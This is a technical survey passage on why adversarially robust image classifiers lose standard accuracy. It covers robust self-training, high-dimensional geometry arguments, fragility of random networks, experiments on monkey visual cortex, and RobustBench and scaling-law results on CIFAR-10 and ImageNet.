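Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, so both training points have the output 1, just as an altered photograph keeps the label of the original. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the condition becomes $10 > 3$, and the extra point raises the standard error from 1 to 2.75 because the model wrongly gives half the weight to the input that varies most. If both inputs vary equally, with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the extra point lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.

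The true rule makes no errors on either kind of input, so the distribution forces no tradeoff here, and the model has enough parameters to represent the rule. Standard error rises because the smallest-norm preference treats all weights alike, although some affect that error much more than others. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra points never raise standard error if all input features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the training data determine every weight. The cause resembles underspecification more than over-tuning, since more than one set of weights fits the training data and the method selects a poor one.

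Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy when training sets were small and hurt it when they were larger. The two results may describe different stages in the growth of the training set. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and others in which, if the perturbations are weak, the loss first grows and then shrinks to nothing as data increases. If the perturbations are strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss persists even with unlimited data.

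### Robust self-training

Unlabelled inputs can supply the missing information about which directions matter, and they are much cheaper than labelled ones. Robust self-training, a method that several groups had proposed in 2019 to improve robustness, uses them in two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data, then use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss that covers the unaltered inputs and their worst allowed perturbations.

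For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the new model's standard error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The method considers all weights that fit the labelled data and give the same output for every allowed version of an input, and picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The candidates form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, that contains the true weights. Moving from any point to the nearest point of a flat set never increases the distance to a member of that set. The squared distance to the true weights is the standard error, so the standard error cannot rise.

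In the three-input example, the ordinary model has weights $(0, 0, 1)$, and the candidates are the weights with $\hat\theta_3 = 1$ and $\hat\theta_1 + \hat\theta_2 = 1$. The candidate whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's minimizes $\hat\theta_1^2 + 10\,\hat\theta_2^2$, which gives $\hat\theta_1 \approx 0.91$ and $\hat\theta_2 \approx 0.09$. Its standard error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the smallest-norm model fitted with the extra point.

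The proof assumes enough unlabelled inputs to know exactly how the inputs vary. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 500,000 unlabelled images, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
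| Robust self-training, adversarial loss | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with robust training on labelled data alone, but it did not remove the tradeoff. With the adversarial loss, its standard accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of ordinary self-training on the same images. For smaller perturbations, robust self-training was more accurate than ordinary training at every training set size. For image rotations and shifts, even robust training without unlabelled data did not lower standard accuracy, and robust self-training raised it from 94.6 to 95.8 per cent. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the tradeoff.

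### Classifiers that are too simple

A family of classifiers can also include accurate classifiers but none that stay accurate under attack, as Nakkiran (2019) shows in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In his first construction, each of $n$ features equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. A linear classifier that adds up the features is almost always right if $n$ is large. With 40,000 features, the sum averages 800 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 200. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

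Schmidt and colleagues analysed nearly the same data and found that rounding also removes the need for extra examples. They tested this by adding a fixed layer at the front of a network to threshold pixel values. The layer greatly reduced the number of digit images needed for robust learning, because pixels in those images are nearly black or white, but it made no significant difference on colour photographs.

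Nakkiran's other construction shows that the extra complexity needed for robustness can be enormous. The label is a function of a string of bits that takes exponential time to compute, but one more input number gives the answer in a faint signal of size $\varepsilon$. An ordinary classifier reads the signal and is always right on unperturbed inputs. An attacker can erase the signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. A more complex classifier can therefore avoid the tradeoff, as a designer with more of the resource does in the allocation model, but it would need an impractical amount of computation.

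Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that capacity explains the tradeoff in practice, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. Yang and colleagues' networks fitted the test images robustly, which supports this view. But a network that robustly fits a fixed set of images may still be too small to be robust on all the images it could be given. Theorems on how many parameters a smooth fit requires are directly relevant to this possibility.

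### A different definition of robust error

The usual robust training objective may be misspecified. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that it favours functions that are too flat. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an ambiguous image and 0.7 for a slightly altered version of it. The usual robust error compares the model's prediction on the altered version with the label probabilities of the original, so it pushes that prediction towards 0.9. A model that gave the true probabilities everywhere would therefore not minimize this error.

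Pang and colleagues compare the prediction at each altered input $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

Here KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, $p$ is the true distribution, and $p_\theta$ is the model's. Pang and colleagues call this quantity the self-consistent robust error. The true probabilities minimize it, so accuracy and robustness have the same optimum.

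The true probabilities for photographs are unknown, so nobody can compute this error directly. Pang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of distance, it differs from the usual error by at most a constant that reflects how quickly the true probabilities change between nearby inputs. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but below that constant the model becomes smoother than the true probabilities. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with a million computer-generated images, they found that replacing KL divergence with a squared difference raised standard accuracy from 86.0 to 88.6 per cent and accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 60.7 to 61.0 per cent. They state that a tradeoff still exists in practice and attribute it to finite data.

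The new definition reconciles accuracy and robustness partly by assumption. Pang and colleagues keep the usual measure of robust accuracy because they assume that no allowed change to an input alters its most probable label. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues violates this assumption, since the attack there makes the wrong label more probable. A model with the true probabilities would have a self-consistent robust error of zero on that distribution, but attackers would still fool it more than 99 per cent of the time. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from uncertain labels, that the errors even the best possible classifier makes limit the robust accuracy anyone can prove.

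### People as evidence that a robust classifier exists

Much of this work assumes that an accurate and robust classifier exists because people classify images accurately and robustly. Nakkiran rejects an inherent tradeoff for this reason, though he writes only that people "appear to" classify images robustly. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the allowed changes are too small for people to notice, so people are robust to them by definition. This is convincing for invisible changes, since a person who cannot tell two images apart will give them the same label, even if an attacker chose the change. Showing that people are robust to visible changes would take an experiment in which attackers search for changes that mislead people, and these papers do not report one.

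The claim about accuracy is less secure, because Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks. Their theorem is also compatible with a person who scores 95 per cent and is hard to fool, since with $p = 0.95$ it allows a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time both with and without an attacker.

A better version of the argument relies on how the photographs were labelled. If people labelled them by eye, changes that people cannot see do not alter the correct label, so a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to those changes, apart from labelling errors. The argument does not apply when the label records something a person could not see in the image. A classifier for photographs of moles may be trained on biopsy results, and the patterns that predict those results could be faint enough for an attacker to reverse without visibly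 changing the photograph.

Even where the argument holds, it shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that a network can learn one from the available data. People have years of visual experience before they see a benchmark, whereas a network trained only on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs.

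## The case that fragility comes from high dimension, not from optimization

Some researchers attribute fragility to the number of input dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies in or close to any region that is not tiny. A classifier that makes a few errors would then have one near most inputs, however it was trained.

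### Why most points lie near an edge

If the northern half of a sphere of radius 1 is coloured red, the red half and all points within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface, cover 55 per cent of the sphere in three dimensions and about 99 per cent in 500 dimensions. This happens because the squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 500$ that is 0.045, so few points lie more than 0.1 from the equator.

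The shape of the red region doesn't matter. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when one adds all points within a given distance. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a ball has the smallest surface for its volume. So at least about 99 per cent of the 500-dimensional sphere lies within 0.1 of any region that covers half of it, even a scattered one. Isoperimetry is also used to prove bounds on how many parameters a model needs to fit data smoothly.

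### From a few errors to an error near every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to a classifier's mistakes. Their inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around a pole. A single coordinate closely follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cap starts at a height of $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $\alpha$ is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $\mu$. A typical point lies near the equator, at height zero. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

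$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \alpha = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution.

| Share of errors | $\alpha$ | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.213 | 0.086 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so these distances are short. To double a distance of 0.104, a model has to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and each network's average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for its error rate.

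Under this bound, the distance to the nearest error can grow as errors become rarer, so accuracy and robustness don't trade off. In optimized fragility, by contrast, the last gains in accuracy reduce robustness.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from the classes instead of the errors. Suppose a classifier calls at most half of the sphere "cat". The rest covers at least half, so almost every point lies within a short distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Cats that are both correctly classified and farther than $\varepsilon$ from another label have to fit into the small area that remains. The share of cats that are safe in this sense is at most

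$$V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $V$ is the highest density of cats relative to an even spread over the sphere. With $n = 500$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $V = 100$, at most 0.3 per cent of cats are safe.

*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends such results to a wide family of distributions and shows that no classifier on them withstands changes about as large as the natural noise. For example, a classifier may get 1 per cent of inputs wrong in a bell-shaped class whose features each have standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who can move an input a total distance of $2.33\sigma$ can then raise the error to at least 50 per cent, and $4.65\sigma$ is enough for 99 per cent. These distances do not grow with the number of features, but a typical input's distance from the centre of its class does, reaching about $55\sigma$ with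 3,072 features.

### A theorem about all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about the distribution of images or the classifier. They consider every possible image of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and finitely many brightness levels. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images, so at most one nonempty class fails to qualify. They prove that, for any $c > 0$, less than a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in any interesting class keep their label under every change of up to $2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$ channel values.

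For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and $c = 1.5$, changing at most 583 of the 150,528 values is enough to relabel more than 97 per cent of the images in the class. The number of changes grows with the width of the image, not its area, so the share of values changed shrinks as images get larger.

The proof treats each image as a node in a network and links two images if they differ in exactly one value. Sets of nodes in this network expand quickly, as sets on the sphere do. If a large part of a class were robust, every image within 583 steps of that part would also belong to the class. But those images would outnumber the images in the class, which is a contradiction.

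No general theorem could lower this bound by much. Dai and Gifford describe a classifier that sums all the channel values and outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the total is below half the maximum. Many images keep their label unless an attacker changes a number of values also proportional to $n$.

The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels images on a screen and leaves meaningless ones, such as random static, unlabelled. If at least half of all images are meaningless, a small change can erase the label of most labelled images. They compare this with line drawings, in which a few altered pixels carry the whole meaning.

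### Networks that nobody has trained

These theorems attribute the fragility to the space of inputs, while other results attribute it to the network before any training. Training usually starts from random weights, and Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* that a small change to the input can flip the output of most such networks if each layer is much narrower than the one before. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some robust classifier exists.

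Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a simple explanation. Their network has one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{l=1}^{k} a_l\,\psi(w_l \cdot x).$$

The weights $w_l$ are random vectors of length about 1, each $a_l$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $\psi$ is each unit's activation function. The input has $d$ numbers and length $\sqrt{d}$.

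1. The terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is about 1 in size.
2. The gradient, which gives the direction and rate of the output's steepest increase, also has a length of about 1.
3. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so the function is almost linear there.

Moving the input about 1 unit up or down the gradient, as needed, therefore reverses the sign of the output. An input with 3,072 numbers has a length of about 55, so this is a change of roughly 2 per cent. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the output about a fiftieth as much.

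Later proofs removed most of the restrictions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) covers networks of any width. Montanari and Wu add that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one step along the gradient finds them.

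Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, connects the two lines of work. Rotating the input of a random network has the same statistical effect as drawing new random weights, so isoperimetry on the set of rotations shows that some slight rotation of the input usually reverses the sign of the output. For convolutional networks, the relevant dimension in the theorem is the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has only three, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network that takes photographs directly as input.

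### Random networks and random forests

The results on random weights count against the comparison with highly optimized tolerance. In Carlson and Doyle's model, a randomly planted forest has no special weak spots, and hypersensitivity appears only in designed forests. If a network is already fragile when its weights are random, tuning cannot have caused that fragility.

However, fragility to a worst-case disturbance is not quite the same as fragility to a new distribution of disturbances. Carlson and Doyle changed the distribution of sparks but did not aim them at the worst site. An arsonist who could choose the site would burn the giant cluster of any randomly planted forest above the percolation threshold. Such a forest is therefore vulnerable to the worst case although it tolerates most random disturbances, and the same is true of a random network. The theorems thus count against tuning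 as the origin of adversarial examples, but they provide little evidence about whether tuning makes a model worse on data from a new hospital or camera.

An untrained network's output is also arbitrary, so reversing it does not reduce accuracy. Training changes the weights and could increase or reduce the network's initial sensitivity.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

If geometry makes every classifier fragile, brains should be fragile too. Guo, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022). They showed photographs to a monkey and recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognize objects. An attack needs a model of its target, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used it to design small changes to the photographs. They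 showed the changed photographs to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the cycle over six days.

For each site they divided the change in response by the site's ordinary variation across photographs, and did the same for units in the corresponding layer of artificial networks. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units of two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' measured sensitivities are lower bounds, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model, whereas the attacks on the networks had full access.

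Some of the changes were so small that people comparing the altered and original photographs noticed a difference 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. These changes had a total distance of 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At an average distance of 4, the attack made a site respond to photographs from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responded to those from its most preferred.

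Guo and colleagues' result weakens but does not refute the argument that a robust classifier must be possible because people are one. A monkey's perception may be more robust than its single neurons if later stages correct their errors, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether the images changed what the monkey perceived. The result also does not separate the effect of geometry from that of tuning, because natural selection and experience tune a visual system too, and Carlson and Doyle expect the same fragility in organisms.

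### Where the geometric assumptions fail

Isoperimetry on a sphere applies to inputs spread evenly over it, and photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, Shafahi and colleagues bound the share of safe inputs in a class by

$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class and $\varepsilon$ the total distance. If a class were spread evenly over all possible images ($U = 1$), a distance of 1 would put over 99.9 per cent of it at risk. But suppose the class uses only half the range of each of 3,072 values. Then $U = 2^{3072}$, and the bound guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18, when two random images are only about 23 apart.

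The measure of distance matters as much. Half of all possible images have a first pixel value below 0.5. If an attacker may change every value by at most 8 steps out of 255, only 53 per cent of all images are in that half or can be moved into it. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is weak for this kind of limit, which most experiments use. Adversarial examples found under such a limit need another explanation.

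Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on handwritten digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed a set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary mostly along a few directions, which leaves room for errors to lie much farther away. Even on the two spheres, errors are not inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns from a modest amount of data to classify them almost perfectly, even under attack.

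Dai and Gifford's theorem avoids assumptions about the distribution by counting all possible images, nearly all of which look like static, so every photograph of a cat could belong to the small robust share of its class without violating the theorem. The changes it allows can also be obvious. In the example above, changing 583 values can completely recolour 194 pixels, enough for a thin line across most of the picture.

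Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool without changing the number of pixels, which is further evidence against a purely geometric cause. Shafahi and colleagues raised the dimension of handwritten digits without making them more complex, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They prove that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers on the larger digits, but adversarially trained classifiers matched the theorem. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many values. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the dimension.

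### Telling geometry from tuning

One could test the two positions by measuring, at random initialization and throughout training, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, divided by the input's norm. If optimization causes the fragility, this ratio should fall as the training loss falls. If geometry or the architecture causes it, the ratio should stay near its initial value, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ according to the theorems.

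Daniely and Schacham's experiments allow a rough comparison between trained and random networks. They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, with inputs scaled to a length of 28. At that scale, the theorem for random weights predicts adversarial examples at a distance on the order of 1. For most digits, they found adversarial examples a few units away from the input, so training had not obviously made the networks more fragile. But the theorem leaves constants and logarithmic factors open, so a firm comparison would require measuring the random networks directly.

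Gilmer and colleagues tracked the distance to the nearest error on the two spheres during training. In 500 dimensions it levelled off at about 0.18, while in fewer than 100 dimensions the attack eventually found no errors, which fits the geometric account. But they also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. This network makes no errors if every axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although most of its axes had the wrong length. A random point lies only slightly along each axis, so the effects of axes that are too long and too short cancel out, but an attacker can move a point towards an axis of the wrong length.

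They then started this network from weights that made no errors and continued ordinary training. This lowered the average loss on test data but rapidly raised the worst-case loss, as optimized fragility predicts, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The number of dimensions stayed at 500, so it cannot account for the change. However, the same network ended up error-free when it trained from a random start on 50 million fresh points.

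A similar test on photographs could start with an adversarially trained network and continue with ordinary training. If robust accuracy fell, dimension alone could not be setting the level of fragility. This would not prove that tuning was the cause, because a tradeoff forced by the data would produce the same fall. Repeating the test with much more data would help tell the two explanations apart, since only a forced tradeoff would have to remain.

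## How much accuracy robust training costs now

Researchers have been adding data to robust training since 2019, so published classifiers already show part of how the tradeoff changes as training sets grow. The accuracy lost to robust training is the difference in standard accuracy between an ordinary classifier and a robustly trained one. This loss means little without the robust accuracy gained at a stated $\varepsilon$, because a method that hardly changes a classifier also hardly lowers its accuracy.

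### Eighteen classifiers in 2018

Early evidence suggested that accuracy itself made classifiers fragile. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2017, none of them designed to resist attacks. For each one, they took the images it classified correctly from a set of 1,000 and searched for the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong label. AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.9 per cent, withstood the largest changes. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7 per cent, was the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

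$$\text{largest pixel change needed} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{error rate}),$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, or about 10 steps out of 255, and 0.011 for NASNet, or about 3 steps. Each halving of the error rate lowers the tolerated change by 0.02.

The line fits optimized fragility, but it describes only the six classifiers with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network, had an accuracy of 59.1 per cent, about as low as AlexNet's, and was among the easiest to fool. Within three families of similar networks, the deeper versions were slightly more robust as well as more accurate. Architecture affected robustness more than size did. The 18 classifiers differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of accuracy.

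The formula also fails for more accurate classifiers, because the tolerated change it gives is zero at an error rate of about 12 per cent and negative below that. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, lists ordinary ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of up to 91 per cent, which is an error rate of 9 per cent.

### Small photographs, changes of 8 steps

Robustly trained classifiers give a more direct measure of the accuracy lost. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It excludes defences that mainly make adversarial examples harder to find, such as those that add randomness, and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a stronger attack. One entry fell from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent this way. The scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

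The table is based on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ as of April 2026. All the networks are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers and then the width.

| Year | Network | Images added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
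| 2019 | 34-10, TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

TRADES, which gives errors near the decision boundary an adjustable weight, gained 9 points of robust accuracy over the 2018 network and lost 2 points of standard accuracy. The two 2020 rows show the same network trained with and without extra photographs. The photographs added 5.8 points of standard accuracy and 8.7 points of robust accuracy. Enlarging the network had a smaller effect. With extra photographs, the 2020 method gave a 28-10 network 89.5 per cent standard and 62.8 per cent robust accuracy, and the larger 70-16 network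 scored 1.6 and 3.1 points higher.

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures that resemble their training images. The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The 2023 entry, whose title credits better diffusion models, used half as many images as the 2021 entry with the same network but scored about 4.5 points higher on both measures. The training recipes also differed, so image quality may not explain the whole gain.

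RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data. If a diffusion model is trained only on the 50,000 original photographs, its images contain no new information. The gain from using them would then mean that robust training had failed to extract information already in the training set. This interpretation is less certain when outside data enter indirectly, for example through a filter trained on other images.

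The apparent accuracy loss from robust training fell from 7.6 points to 1.1 between 2018 and 2024, measured against the ordinary network in the first row. This comparison is lenient because that network is smaller and was trained without added images. Raghunathan and colleagues reached 96.4 per cent with ordinary self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images, which would put the loss at 2.7 points. The best ordinary classifiers come close to 100 per cent, which would put it at about 6.

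The 2024 network also remains easy to attack. Of every 100 test images, it gets about 6 wrong without any attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 20.

### Larger photographs, changes of 4 steps

Progress on ImageNet has come mainly from larger networks, newer designs and better starting weights. In a May 2026 copy, Croce and colleagues' model tables use a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 4/255$ for ImageNet, half the limit for CIFAR-10.

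| Year | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) developed a training scheme that works across several of the newer designs. It starts from strong pretrained networks instead of random weights, so the network doesn't have to learn object recognition from scratch during robust training. Under this scheme, the smallest ConvNeXt in the tables reached 72.7 per cent standard and 49.5 per cent robust accuracy, and the largest improved both, to 77.0 and 57.7.

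Robust training still lowers accuracy on ImageNet. The best robust network, a Swin-L, is now more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, but Swin-L is a much larger and newer network that also does better with ordinary training. When *VanillaBench* compared robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 to 20 points less accurate. The two ResNet-50 rows differ by 12.5 points, which is within that range. Additional training data did the most to reduce the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, but it has hardly been tried on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust classifiers in *VanillaBench* used none.

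### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images. They then fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results and used them to find the combination that gives the most robustness for a given amount of computation. Earlier record holders had used more computation than they needed for their level of robustness.

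The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and then level off at about 90 per cent. This extrapolates from about 74 per cent and assumes that training methods stay roughly the same. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, cite the study's conclusion that matching human performance with current techniques would take far more computation than training the large language models of the time.

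To find out why robust accuracy might have a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. Changing every pixel by up to 8 steps can apparently turn some small, blurry photographs into pictures of something else, or of nothing recognizable.

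Several arguments that a perfect robust classifier can exist assume that the allowed changes never alter the correct answer, and this finding undermines that assumption. Yang and colleagues' measurements don't rule out this finding, because two photographs can be far apart while an ambiguous picture lies close to one of them. However, the ceiling limits robust accuracy, not standard accuracy. A classifier has to give up standard accuracy only if the altered images look like ordinary photographs with another label.

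The human study was small, and the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who searched for changes that mislead people might push human accuracy below 90 per cent. Robust networks and people may also make different mistakes. The ImageNet study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 classifiers from RobustBench, in addition to the four it used to make its images, and concludes that robust classifiers do not necessarily categorize images as people do.

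### How much data robust learning can need

Prach and Lampert prove that a shortage of data can make robust learning impossible in practice even when a perfect robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions in the data model of Schmidt and colleagues, but it roughly doubles with each added dimension in Prach and Lampert's "No Free Robustness" theorem.

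In this construction, the number of inputs depends on the size of the training set. With 50,000 examples, each example has 23 input numbers. The first 22 are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label.

1. An ordinary learner reads the sign of the last number and is always right.
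2. A perfect robust classifier exists. It rounds the first 22 numbers to $+1$ or $-1$, which undoes any small change, and looks up the label under the rule.
3. An attacker sets the last number to zero, so a learner has to know the rule.
4. The training set covers at most 1.2 per cent of the combinations. If the rule could be any rule at all, the known labels reveal nothing about the others, and the learner can only guess.

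On average over all possible rules, robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2^d} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{50{,}000}{2^{23}} \approx 50.6\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs. Nakkiran's construction also hides the answer in a faint signal, but there the obstacle is computation, whereas here it is information.

Similar photographs usually have the same label, while most of the rules in the theorem label neighbouring combinations without any pattern. The theorem shows that the shortage can be extreme, and Prach and Lampert ran experiments to see whether the same happens with real images.

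They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If such a network's score for the correct label exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, no allowed change to the image can alter its answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. They set $\varepsilon$ to a total distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is less than one step per pixel value, compared with 8 steps on the leaderboard.

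Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. The researchers kept computation constant by training for proportionally more passes on the smaller sets. More computation without more data helped much less, and the gains levelled off. The networks reached about 62 per cent with 50,000 images. At 5 points per doubling, they would reach 82 per cent with 800,000. The best network of this kind that the researchers cite was trained with a million extra generated images and reached 78.1 per cent, so the trend continues for a while but weakens.

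In another experiment, Prach and Lampert tested whether photographs contain a faint but useful signal like the last number in the theorem. They sorted the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary from strongest to weakest, kept only some of them, and trained an ordinary network and a certified network on what was left.

| Directions kept | Share of the variation | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | Certified network, robust accuracy |
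|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| Strongest 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All but the strongest 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| Strongest 16 and weakest 2,560 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network can reach 85 per cent standard accuracy using only directions that account for 2 per cent of the variation in photographs, but a certified network does no better than guessing with them. Photographs thus contain the kind of signal that the theorem needs. But removing all those directions lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points, so most of the useful information in them is also in the directions with more variation. This suggests that ignoring them would reduce accuracy only modestly, though non-robust features may not line up with these directions.

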